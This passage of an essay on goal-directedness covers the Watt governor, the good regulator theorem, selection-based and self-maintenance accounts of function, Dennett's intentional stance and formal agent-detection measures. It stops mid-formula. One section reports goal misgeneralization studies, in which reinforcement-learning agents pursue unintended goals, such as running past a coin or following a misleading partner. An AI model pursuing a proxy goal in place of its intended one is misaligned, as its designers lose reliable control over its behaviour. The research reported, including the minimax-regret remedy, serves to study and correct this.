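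In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can regulate something without representing anything. A computer doing the same job might measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate the correction, move the valve and start again. It would need symbols for the speed and the pressure, whereas the governor has no symbols and no separate steps. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine affect each other continuously, and van Gelder thought equations for this mutual influence explained the governor better than a program would. He suggested that much of cognition might work the same way.

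The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed, and that the valve responds to it for that reason. If the gears slipped, the balls would drop while the engine raced, and the valve would open when it ought to close. The arm angle would then look much like an inner state that is wrong about the engine's speed. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist this reading mainly because all the parts of the governor act on one another by force. But a force can still carry information about its cause, so this does not refute Bechtel.

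Even if Bechtel is right that the governor's arms represent speed, they represent only the engine's actual speed. No part of the governor represents the target speed. The gearing, the arms and the linkage to the valve together determine the speed at which the engine settles. The governor could therefore have a goal in the systems sense without representing it.

In 1970, Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator to achieve the lowest possible entropy of outcomes always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. They used this entropy, which is lower when the outcomes are more predictable, as their measure of success. The theorem seemed to show that every successful regulator must contain more than a feedback mechanism.

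Suppose nights are either cold or mild, and a heater has a high and a low setting. High on a cold night and low on a mild night both produce 20 degrees, low on a cold night produces 10, and high on a mild night produces 30. The regulator with the most predictable outcome uses high on cold nights and low on mild ones. If it sometimes chose low on cold nights, the outcomes would be more varied. In general, a regulator that chooses at random between actions with different results can always lower the entropy of its outcomes by favouring one of them. Choosing at random between actions with the same result doesn't change the outcome, but it is needlessly complicated. The simplest regulator with the most predictable outcome therefore follows a rule that assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

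This is much less than "model" usually means. The rule for the heater has two lines and does not predict the weather. Conant and Ashby noted that some equally successful regulators are not models in their sense, because they are more complicated than necessary. Their paper's title therefore overstates the theorem. They also considered the governor's kind of regulation inferior, because it can act only after an error has occurred. They contrasted it with a cow in an icy wind, which senses the cold through its skin and produces more heat before its blood has cooled.

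The discussion of John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) raises two further difficulties. The first is that a predictable outcome need not be a good one. If streets tend to fill with rubbish, and cleaning them succeeds only sometimes, a regulator that does nothing may produce the most predictable result. Wentworth replies that choosing the right variable can make the measure track good outcomes, though he agrees that the original proof does not cover this. The second is that he considers the theorem trivial for feedback control. A feedback controller already responds to the system's state, so showing that its action depends on that state adds very little.

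Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers all good regulators but gives "model" a different meaning. An observer first chooses a set of good states. The regulator is good if there is some group of good combined states of regulator and environment that the two never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each regulator state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that group.

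For example, suppose a thermostat turns a heater on at 20 degrees and off at 24. The room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree per step with it off, and the observer counts 19 to 25 as good. The room is always between 20 and 23 while the heater is on, and between 21 and 24 while it is off, so the observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is in the corresponding range. When the reading reaches 24, the heater goes off and the belief changes to "between 21 and 24". If the heater is on and the reading is 22, the heater stays on and the belief is still "between 20 and 23", which is vaguer than the reading would justify. The theorem allows this because beliefs may lose information as long as they never exclude the true state.

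Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs and the good states belong to the observer as much as to the system. They also accept that the model may be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator, and its single belief, which never changes, is that the door is in an acceptable position. By contrast, a detective's beliefs change with each clue, and the model attributed to the detective would reflect real knowledge. The theorem therefore does not show that the governor contains a model in any sense that van Gelder denied.

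Baltieri and colleagues make a similar point by describing the governor as if it made inferences. They use active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to reduce the difference between what it senses and what it predicts. The imagined agent senses the angle of the arms, ψ, and assumes that it reflects a hidden state that tends towards a value ψ₀. Both the sensing and the hidden state are subject to random error. If the agent assumes that the hidden state returns to ψ₀ very quickly, its estimate settles at ψ₀ almost at once, and the model reduces to a rule for action: the agent changes its action at a rate proportional to −(ψ − ψ₀). With suitable constants, this rule is the same as the engineers' equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

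Baltieri and colleagues chose the constants to produce this match, so it is less surprising than it sounds. They do not think the governor makes inferences. That would be like saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before moving. They call it a category mistake to look for the model inside the governor, because the model's random errors represent an observer's uncertainty, not parts of the machine. They add that the roles could be reversed, with the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

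*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between a system being a model, from an observer's point of view, and having a model that it uses. It proposes that we have reason to say a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. Describing the governor in terms of inference leads back to an equation that engineers already had.

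## Goals fixed by selection, design or self-maintenance

People call a clouded eye defective because it can't do what eyes are for. This kind of failure is impossible if having a goal just means returning to a set point. A feedback mechanism that breaks no longer returns to its set point, so it would have no goal to fail at. Some philosophers explain what a thing is for by where it came from, and others by what the rest of the body needs from it.

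### Selected functions

In an influential 1973 definition, Larry Wright said that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Their thumping noise played no part in this, so only pumping is a function. Wright defined goals in a similar way. An animal acts for the sake of a goal if its behaviour tends to bring the goal about and occurs because of that tendency.

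The philosopher Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a laboratory hose that leaks gas and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak persists because it knocked out the scientist, so by Wright's definition that is its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this problem by requiring a history of copying, which the leak lacks. On their accounts, a trait's function is roughly the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier copies of it.

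These accounts allow for failure. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. A trait need not succeed often. Millikan pointed out that the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, although very few do, because sperm still exist only thanks to the few that did. A trait can also misfire in new surroundings. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) mentions insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, apparently mistaking them for water. Selection favoured the insects' ancestors for laying in water, so an insect that lays on a bonnet has failed, even if it reliably lays there.

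Okasha observes that a trait can have a function without having a goal, since it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that natural selection alone does not give an animal reasons of its own. Some moths dive when they hear a bat. Natural selection explains why they have nerves that connect hearing to diving, but no moth acquired the connection because diving had helped that moth before. A rat that learns to press a lever is different, because the link between seeing the lever and pressing it formed in that rat when pressing brought food. On Dretske's view, a bacterium's swimming has a selected function, but only an animal that learns, like the rat, acts for reasons of its own.

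### Which effect selection favoured

Wright used his light-tracking plankton to argue that a behaviour's function can differ from its goal. Okasha agrees that this can happen when the two merely occur together, but doubts Wright's suggestion that the function can be a later effect of reaching the goal. If selection favoured a behaviour for a benefit that came from reaching the goal, it also favoured the behaviour for reaching the goal. Calling one step in such a chain "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

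The plankton may be a case of this kind. Okasha treats escape from predators as something that accompanies constant light. But many fish hunt by sight, so dim water may be what protects the plankton. In that case, selection favoured them both for staying in dim water and for escaping fish.

When two effects occur together, we can ask which one made the difference. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by letting the smaller ones fall through holes. If the smallest balls are all green, green balls collect at the bottom, but the toy selects for size, not colour. Biologists can sometimes find evidence of what made the difference in the past. In 2001 Christophe Cousyn, Luc De Meester and colleagues hatched dormant water-flea eggs from the mud of a pond whose fish numbers had changed over about 30 years. The fleas' inherited responses to light had changed along with the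 number of fish, which is good evidence that predators had shaped those responses.

### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Davidson concluded that Swampman's words would mean nothing, because Swampman had never learned them. If functions come from selection, Swampman's heart also lacks the function of pumping blood, because it wasn't produced by copying any earlier heart. And if a goal requires a history of selection or learning, Swampman isn't trying to get food when he walks to the fridge.

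Millikan accepted this kind of conclusion. Her theory was about what functions are in the actual world, much like the chemists' discovery that water is H₂O, so it need not match what people would say about imaginary cases. Swampman would also start acquiring a history at once. Justin Garson, another philosopher of biology, argues that a brain gives its connections new functions when it keeps some and loses others because of their effects.

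This defence works better for functions than for goals. Anyone who wanted to keep Swampman away from the food would do well to assume that he was trying to get it, and his nervous system would work exactly as Davidson's did. The same difficulty arises in a more realistic case, that of the first moth with a mutation that made it dive from bats. Selection had not favoured any of its ancestors for diving, so its dives had no selected function, even though its descendants dive in the same way and their dives do have one.

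### Mayr's evolved program

Mayr also relied on evolutionary history, but he placed the goal inside the organism, in an evolved program that guides a process to its end point. The program exists before the process begins, so the end point doesn't have to act backwards in time. A salmon whose home stream has dried up still has its program, so Mayr could still say what the fish is trying to reach. He distinguished closed programs, whose genetic instructions are fixed, from open ones, which learning can modify. The salmon's memory of the smell of its stream would belong to an open program.

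Nagel objected that people judge whether a process has a goal without observing a program. Okasha replies that how people recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. He is more convinced by the objection that genes do not work much like a program. Which genes are active depends on signals from the rest of the body and from outside it. In many turtles, for example, nest temperature determines whether an egg develops into a male or a female. Mayr could call this an open program, but he also held that the program starts the process, and here the genes and the surroundings act together.

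Okasha suggests keeping Mayr's idea of an internal cause but replacing the program with an inner representation of the end state. This fits much animal behaviour. It is harder to apply to a tadpole's development, because the tadpole's genes would have to represent an adult frog, and biologists and philosophers disagree about whether genes represent such things.

### Fitness as a utility function

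Evolutionary biologists often treat a whole organism as if its overriding goal were to maximise its fitness, roughly its success in leaving descendants. Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) examines the parallel between this idea and utility maximisation in economics. Natural selection is supposed to explain why the organism behaves as if it had this goal.

Honeybee workers, for example, eat eggs that other workers lay but usually leave the queen's eggs alone. Workers do not mate, and unfertilised eggs develop into males, so worker-laid eggs would all become males. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's sons is 3/8 if that worker is her full sister, and 1/8 if they have different fathers. If the queen has mated with ten males in equal shares, the average for other workers' sons is 0.1 × 3/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.15, which is less than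 1/4. A worker that eats other workers' eggs therefore helps closer relatives. Inclusive fitness is a measure that counts such effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness. Okasha notes that a biologist may say the bee "wants" the queen's offspring to be reared instead, but that this describes why the behaviour evolved, and the bee itself is following its hormones.

It is harder to say exactly what takes the place of utility. Suppose good and bad years are equally common. A risky plant type leaves 4 offspring in a good year and an average of 0.5 in a bad one, while a cautious type leaves 1.5 every year. The risky type averages more offspring per year, 2.25 against 1.5. But over one good year and one bad year its numbers multiply by 4 × 0.5 = 2, while the cautious type's multiply by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the cautious type takes over in the long run.

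If luck instead varies from plant to plant, so that half the risky plants do well every year, the risky type multiplies by 2.25 each year and wins. Each risky plant still has an even chance of 4 or 0.5, but selection now favours that gamble over 1.5 for certain, whereas before it favoured the certain 1.5. No utility function defined only on a plant's own number of offspring can fit both cases, because under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem the same lottery always has the same expected utility. To keep the parallel, a biologist has to define fitness relative to how the rest of the population is doing.

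The parallel also requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose. Each trait can have its own function, but an organism has an overall goal only if its traits evolved to serve the same end. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome with genes that stop them from making sperm with a Y chromosome. This helps the X chromosome spread but leaves the male with far fewer working sperm. A liver fluke can make the ant it lives in climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, but does not serve the ant's fitness.

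Okasha argues that organisms usually suppress such conflicts, so treating an organism as an agent with a goal captures a real pattern that a list of separate functions would miss. This is a good reason to use the model, but it does not show that animals pursue fitness the way a rat pursues food. For example, a full rat stops eating even if another meal would leave it with more descendants.

### Goals from self-maintenance

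In *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2017), Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich base an organism's goals on how it works now. Its activity helps maintain the conditions on which that activity depends. For example, the heart needs the oxygen that the lungs take in, and the lungs need the blood that the heart pumps. Mossio and Bich conclude that the organism's goal is its own continued existence as a system of this kind, and that its parts have functions because they contribute to that goal.

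In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain how this gives a standard for success and failure. The rest of the body depends on the heart to pump at a rate that suits what the body is doing. A heart that beats too slowly is therefore failing, regardless of what earlier hearts did. On this account, Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat.

A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Defenders of the self-maintenance account usually reply that an organism, unlike a flame, makes the parts that keep it going, such as its membranes and blood vessels.

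Barandiaran and Rama extend the account from bodies to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject with goals, and that standards for behaviour arise only from a web of habits that depend on one another. They apply this to a well-known mistake, in which a baby who has found a toy several times under cover A watches somebody hide it under cover B and still reaches for A. They explain the mistake as poor coordination among the baby's own goals and ways of acting, without referring to what natural selection favoured.

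Some apparent goals do not help an organism maintain itself. In *Antechinus*, a group of small marsupials, males mate so frantically that they suffer internal bleeding and liver damage and die shortly after the breeding season. DiFrisco and Gawne note that males kept from mating live longer. If an organism's only goal is its own survival, the males' mating is a malfunction. Some defenders of the self-maintenance account answer that the system being maintained includes a series of generations. This lets the account include reproduction, but goals then depend on more than how the individual works now.

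Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, use self-maintenance more modestly, only to decide which entities are candidates for having goals. They ask what would happen if somebody removed a biological entity and put it back at a random place in its normal environment. Most organisms would survive, and so would many single cells and whole honeybee colonies. A human gene or a heart generally would not, because it has to be in a particular place in a larger system. Some pieces of DNA, called autonomous retrotransposons, pass this test because they encode the proteins that copy them around the genome.

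The test's result depends on the chosen environment. For example, a chromosome put back at random in the cell nucleus can still be copied, but one left outside the nucleus cannot. Bourrat and Barron accept this and do not claim that everything that passes the test really has goals. They limit the test to biological systems, so it does not settle whether a machine could have goals without maintaining itself.

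### Whether the whole animal acts

Even in an organism that has goals, some processes may serve a purpose without being something the organism does. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings. The legs may move the same way in both cases, but the spider guides them only in the first. Frankfurt also gave the example of a person's pupils, which widen when the light fades. The movement is purposeful and a mechanism controls it, but the person does not. Feedback can therefore give part of an animal a goal, but it doesn't follow that the animal has that goal.

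In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), Tyler Burge argued that very simple animals can act without having beliefs or representing what they are after, as long as the behaviour comes from the whole individual. A spider acts when it walks to its prey, but its digestion is only a process inside it. Burge tried to exclude bacteria, although a swimming bacterium moves its whole body and maintains itself. Whether it counts as acting depends on how much coordination is needed for behaviour to come from the whole individual.

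DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that it is ever useful to cite the whole organism as the cause of a behaviour. In mammals, for example, the whole animal follows a daily rhythm of sleep and waking, but a small group of brain cells largely controls that rhythm. They also argue that no experiment could test the whole against its parts, since nobody can change the whole without changing a part. This is a strong objection to treating the whole as an extra cause, but a weaker one against Frankfurt and Burge, who can say that the spider's walking just is a certain kind of coordination among its parts. An experimenter could test whether this coordination or the boy's string was moving the legs.

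### Whether organisms have agency

The doubt about whole organisms is part of a broader attack on the idea that all organisms have agency, here meaning the capacity to pursue goals and determine one's own behaviour. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, hold that there is no life without agency. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that organismal agency is not an empirically meaningful property. In their view, the goals of most organisms are simply adaptations, which natural selection explains, and only animals with complex nervous systems also have psychological goals. They therefore see nothing left to explain with a third notion of agency that applies to yeast, ferns and mammals alike.

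They reject the idea that any reliable end state is a goal, because multicellular organisms reliably end up dead. They also ask what it would add to say that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing. Nobody can detect that goal except by watching the wound heal, and it doesn't predict cases where healing goes wrong, as when a tumour forms. Research on signalling molecules and feedback between cells can explain both the healing and the failures.

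In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Ball argues that it is a category error to treat agency as a rival to mechanistic explanations, because agency is something for mechanisms to explain. Biologists still use the concept of photosynthesis even though chemists can describe each step of it. Ball also denies that natural selection leaves nothing to explain. Hunger is an adaptation, but biologists still want to know how it works and what an animal does about it. A hungry fox may ignore a hare because it is tending its young or because the chase looks too dangerous. Chasing the hare, tending the young and avoiding danger may all be adaptive, so calling them adaptive does not predict which one the fox will choose.

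DiFrisco and Gawne mainly attack the claim that agency lies beyond mechanisms and natural selection. Ball also rejects that claim, so the two sides are closer than they appear, though they still disagree about whether agency is a single phenomenon. Fulda proposes in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that a scientific account of agency must show both where agency fits among ordinary causes and that some explanations cannot do without it. Ball has a good answer to the first requirement. For the second, he has a promising research question about how organisms weigh competing needs, but not yet a general theory that covers both a fox and a virus.

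### Machines built for a purpose

On the usual view, a thermostat's function comes from the people who design and use it. If the owner moves it from a living room to a greenhouse, its function becomes keeping the plants warm, although its feedback loop is unchanged. On a self-maintenance account, the thermostat has no goals of its own, because its switching does nothing to keep it in existence. On the systems account, it does have a goal of its own, because it returns the room to 20 degrees whatever anybody intended.

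However, something made for a purpose can also have goals of its own. Farmers bred sheepdogs to control sheep, but a sheepdog's goals are not just the farmer's. The question is whether something in the dog's own history or organisation gives it goals. The same question arises in machine learning, because engineers choose the reward function but do not write the rules the trained network follows.

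In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions, and training makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than usual. Suppose a network can move left or right, and the probability of moving right is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

where θ is a number that training adjusts. After a move to the right, a simple training rule increases θ by

learning rate × (reward − average reward) × (1 − p).

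If θ starts at 0, p is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward that is 1 above average, θ rises to 0.05 and p to about 0.512. After many such steps, the network nearly always moves right, because moving right led to reward. This fits Wright's definition of behaviour for the sake of a goal and resembles how the rat learned to press the lever.

Dretske's account requires only that learning strengthened a connection because of what the connection did, so it can apply to training that adjusts a single network. Training usually works this way instead of choosing among many competing networks, and a strict theorist might therefore deny that it is selection. A copy of a trained network keeps the relevant history, since it has its connections because the original had them. A network that got the same connections from a random number generator would lack that history, as Swampman does.

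In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin uses Dretske's account to compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Both kinds of network satisfy Dretske's conditions, because both learn to respond selectively to their inputs. But Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents. A network that labels photographs learns to give a better answer to each one, but its answers don't affect which photograph comes next. When a network learns to play a game by reinforcement, its moves change the situation it will face, and training favours moves for their later results.

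This is a good reason to think that some training can give a network goals. But it leaves open which goals the network gets, because several outcomes may have led to the same reward.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

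On the designers' account, the agent's goal is to get the coin, because they built it to do that. On the systems account, its goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level, or perhaps just to keep going right, because it goes that way from many starting points and around many obstacles. On the self-maintenance account, it has no goal, because neither the coin nor the end of the level helps the network continue to exist.

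The answer is less definite on the selected-function account. By Sober's test of what made the difference, training favoured getting the coin, since reaching the end of the level would have earned nothing without it. But the agent got the coin in training by reaching the end, so by Okasha's argument training favoured that too. Wright could say that the agent, like his plankton, has a goal that differs from its function: its goal is to reach the right-hand end, and its function is to get the coin. An agent that runs past the coin would then reach its goal but fail in its function.

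The choice of account affects how one should predict the agent's behaviour and how one should try to correct it. Someone predicting where the agent will go next should assume that it is heading for the end of the level. Getting it to collect coins requires looking at the training, which gave it almost no reason to distinguish the coin from the end. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in even a few per cent of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it.

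Later work found the same problem outside CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a set order. During training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it lost points and could detect the losses. The reward function was correct throughout, but during training, following the partner had worked as well as learning the order.

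Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied a possible remedy in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Suppose the coin is away from the end in only one training level in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end then loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so training for a high average score puts little pressure on it to change. The alternative is to look for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, and train on those more often. The rare levels have high regret because an agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward. They proved that an agent that came close enough to minimising its worst-case regret would not pursue the wrong goal in this way. In grid-world games, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, but they did not always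 find such an agent.

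## Goals as the interpretation that best predicts behaviour

Anyone who assumes that the CoinRun agent is trying to reach the end of the level can predict its behaviour well, even when it runs past the coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does, whatever its history and however it works inside. On this view, Swampman wants food the first time he heads for the fridge.

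### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system. Someone who takes the physical stance calculates what the system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. This is how people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

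Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. They then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. People do this when they play chess against a computer. They can't follow its circuits or its program during the game, but if only one move saves the computer's queen, they expect that move.

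The strategy seems to work for too many things. Dennett's example was the lectern in the hall where he was lecturing. An interpreter could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. Dennett replied that this interpretation lets us predict nothing we couldn't predict without it.

On this view, a thermostat only just qualifies as having beliefs and goals. Its few "beliefs", such as that the room is too cold, are barely about temperature, since the same switch connected to a float could control the water level in a tank. Dennett imagined giving the thermostat more senses and more ways to act. Each addition would reduce the number of other jobs the device could do unchanged, and so would tie its states more closely to rooms and heat. He thought real beliefs did not suddenly appear at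 any point in this series.

Dennett denied that this makes beliefs and goals fictions. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, watching a stockbroker order 500 shares. The broker could have typed the order or telephoned it, and the movements would have been different but the effect on the market the same. Martians who knew only the physics would miss this pattern, although it is real and anyone could discover it.

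In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. Suppose a row of 1,000 black and white squares alternates except for ten errors. Listing every square takes 1,000 binary digits. Stating the rule and the positions of the ten errors takes little more than 100, because each position needs about ten digits. The pattern is real even though the rule is sometimes wrong, and an interpretation of a person can likewise be useful even though people make mistakes. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that there may be no further fact that makes one of them right.

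The best-known difficulty for this view comes from a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list of sensible conversations, yet the intentional stance would predict its replies as well as it predicts a person's. Dennett answered that the list would be far too large for anyone to build, and that in practice only a richly organised system could behave so sensibly. He is probably right about every system anyone will meet. But his answer suggests that good predictions are a sign of organisation inside the system, and a critic can say that the goal consists in that organisation.

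### Comparing agents with devices

Dennett did not say how to measure the advantage of one stance over another. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to calculate it. They call a system a device when we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. An observer can describe any system in both ways and then use Bayes' rule to see which description predicts its behaviour better.

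They tested this on a triangle that moves through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The device models predict each move from the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. There are 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 100 trillion possible rules. In the agent models, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and usually takes the best next step.

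Each model assigns a probability to the path that the triangle actually took. Let D be the average of these probabilities over the device models and A the average over the agent models. If the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds, then

P(agent, given the path) = A/(A + D).

Averaging penalises a family of models that could fit almost anything. When the triangle meets a situation for the first time, the device models together give each of the four moves a probability of only one quarter. They predict the triangle's moves well only if it repeats them when it meets the same situations again.

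The odds were about 940 to 1 that the triangle was an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon, and more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps. Taking 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still strong evidence of an agent, because a simple reactive rule would have had trouble getting there at all. In another trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned back towards the green one, which looked like the behaviour of an agent only if the models allowed for a change of goal.

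The triangle could also follow the walls, turning whenever one was in front of it. The calculation favoured describing it as a device, but this result depends on which goals the observer chose to compare. The only candidates were the four balloons, so the calculation could not have found a goal such as avoiding walls, which an observer might attribute to the triangle. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to an observer's background knowledge.

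The limits on the device models also matter. If a device can be any computer program, one such program combines a general planner with a goal and predicts exactly what the agent model predicts. The agent description can then be shorter by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would reduce this problem.

On this view, a thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without looking ahead. It is a much clearer case of an agent because a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

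### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system's actual behaviour is not enough to identify it as an agent. It gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and so stops water as well as anything trying to stop it. The paper defines agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

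The main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. An experimenter can make left the better choice by either putting the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time or changing the ice so that the mouse usually slips. If the mouse switches to left after enough trials to discover the change, it is choosing its direction because of where the cheese is likely to be, but if it still chooses right, its earlier success was accidental.

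Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the comparison of agents with devices. First, the rock's behaviour fits a goal perfectly, so a method that considers only what a system actually does may count the rock as an agent. Second, when a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour already has a very short description, and mentioning a goal can't shorten it much. The mouse on the ice makes just one such choice, but an experimenter can still find out whether it adapts.

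By Kenton and colleagues' own definition, a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because if somebody replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But designers who had known about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most networks trained by reinforcement learning. The network's policy stops adapting when training ends, so only the network and its training process together count as an agent. A rat that learns that a lever has stopped delivering food counts as an agent by itself.

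Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This brings their account close to those that base goals on selection or design, though they reached it by considering experiments rather than history. Their account fits less well with Dennett's view. The CoinRun agent fails their test when considered on its own, because it keeps heading for the end of the level whatever that achieves, yet treating it as an agent predicts its behaviour very well.

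### Reading inner states as beliefs

The intentional stance attributes beliefs as well as goals, and a rational agent's beliefs change in an orderly way as evidence comes in. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) use this to test whether a machine's inner states can consistently stand for a rational agent's beliefs, assuming the observer knows how the machine works inside. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which an agent tries to earn rewards in a world whose state it cannot see directly.

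The interpreter invents such a problem and assigns a belief to each of the machine's inner states. Whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the new state's belief must be the old state's belief updated on that input by Bayes' rule. The machine's output in each state must also be the best action for an agent with that belief.

For example, suppose a simple machine sniffs for cheese, remembers only whether the latest smell came from the left or the right, and points that way. The smell comes from the correct side 80 per cent of the time. If an interpreter assumes that the cheese stays in one place, a rational agent that began with even odds should be 80 per cent sure that the cheese is on the right after one smell from the right, and 94 per cent sure after two. The machine is in the same state both times, so the interpreter cannot assign that state a single rational belief.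 But if the interpreter assumes that somebody moves the cheese at random before each sniff, earlier smells are useless and 80 per cent is right every time. The machine then counts as a rational agent that wants to point at the cheese.

Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so a rational agent can be entirely wrong about the world it lives in. For example, the machine's real cheese may never move. Allowing false beliefs makes sense of some cases that the systems account could not explain. A salmon swimming towards a stream that has dried up could be acting sensibly on a false belief.

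This freedom allows uninformative readings, like the trivial ones that McGregor and colleagues found for every system. Dennett would reject such readings because they predict nothing, but Biehl and Virgo deliberately replace his question about prediction with one about consistency. Their requirement is also too strict in one respect, because it demands exact use of Bayes' rule and so excludes any system whose beliefs are only roughly rational, as people's are.

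### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to prediction and gives a score for goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. It is partly a response to *Discovering Agents*, which requires the researcher to label some parts of a model as mechanisms without defining what a mechanism is. The same mouse can count as an agent in a model with these labels but not in an equivalent model without them.

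Their example is a mouse that can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and then moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The assumption that it always does what is best for getting cheese would be a poor predictor, because it makes every mistake impossible. MacDermott and colleagues therefore compare the mouse with a range of noisy maximisers. For each average utility that a system could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. For a single choice, such a policy picks each option with a probability proportional to

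e^(β × expected utility of the option).

If β is 0, it chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best option. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(action | situation) − ln(1/number of options) ) ].

Here q is a noisy maximiser for the utility function under test, Σ sums over the system's choices, and E averages over what happens when the system follows its own policy. The score therefore measures how much better the most accurate noisy maximiser predicts the system than random guessing does. It is in nats if the logarithms are natural.

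The noisy maximiser that best predicts this mouse also goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, this happens when β is ln 3, or about 1.1, because 3/(3 + 1/3) = 0.9. The score is

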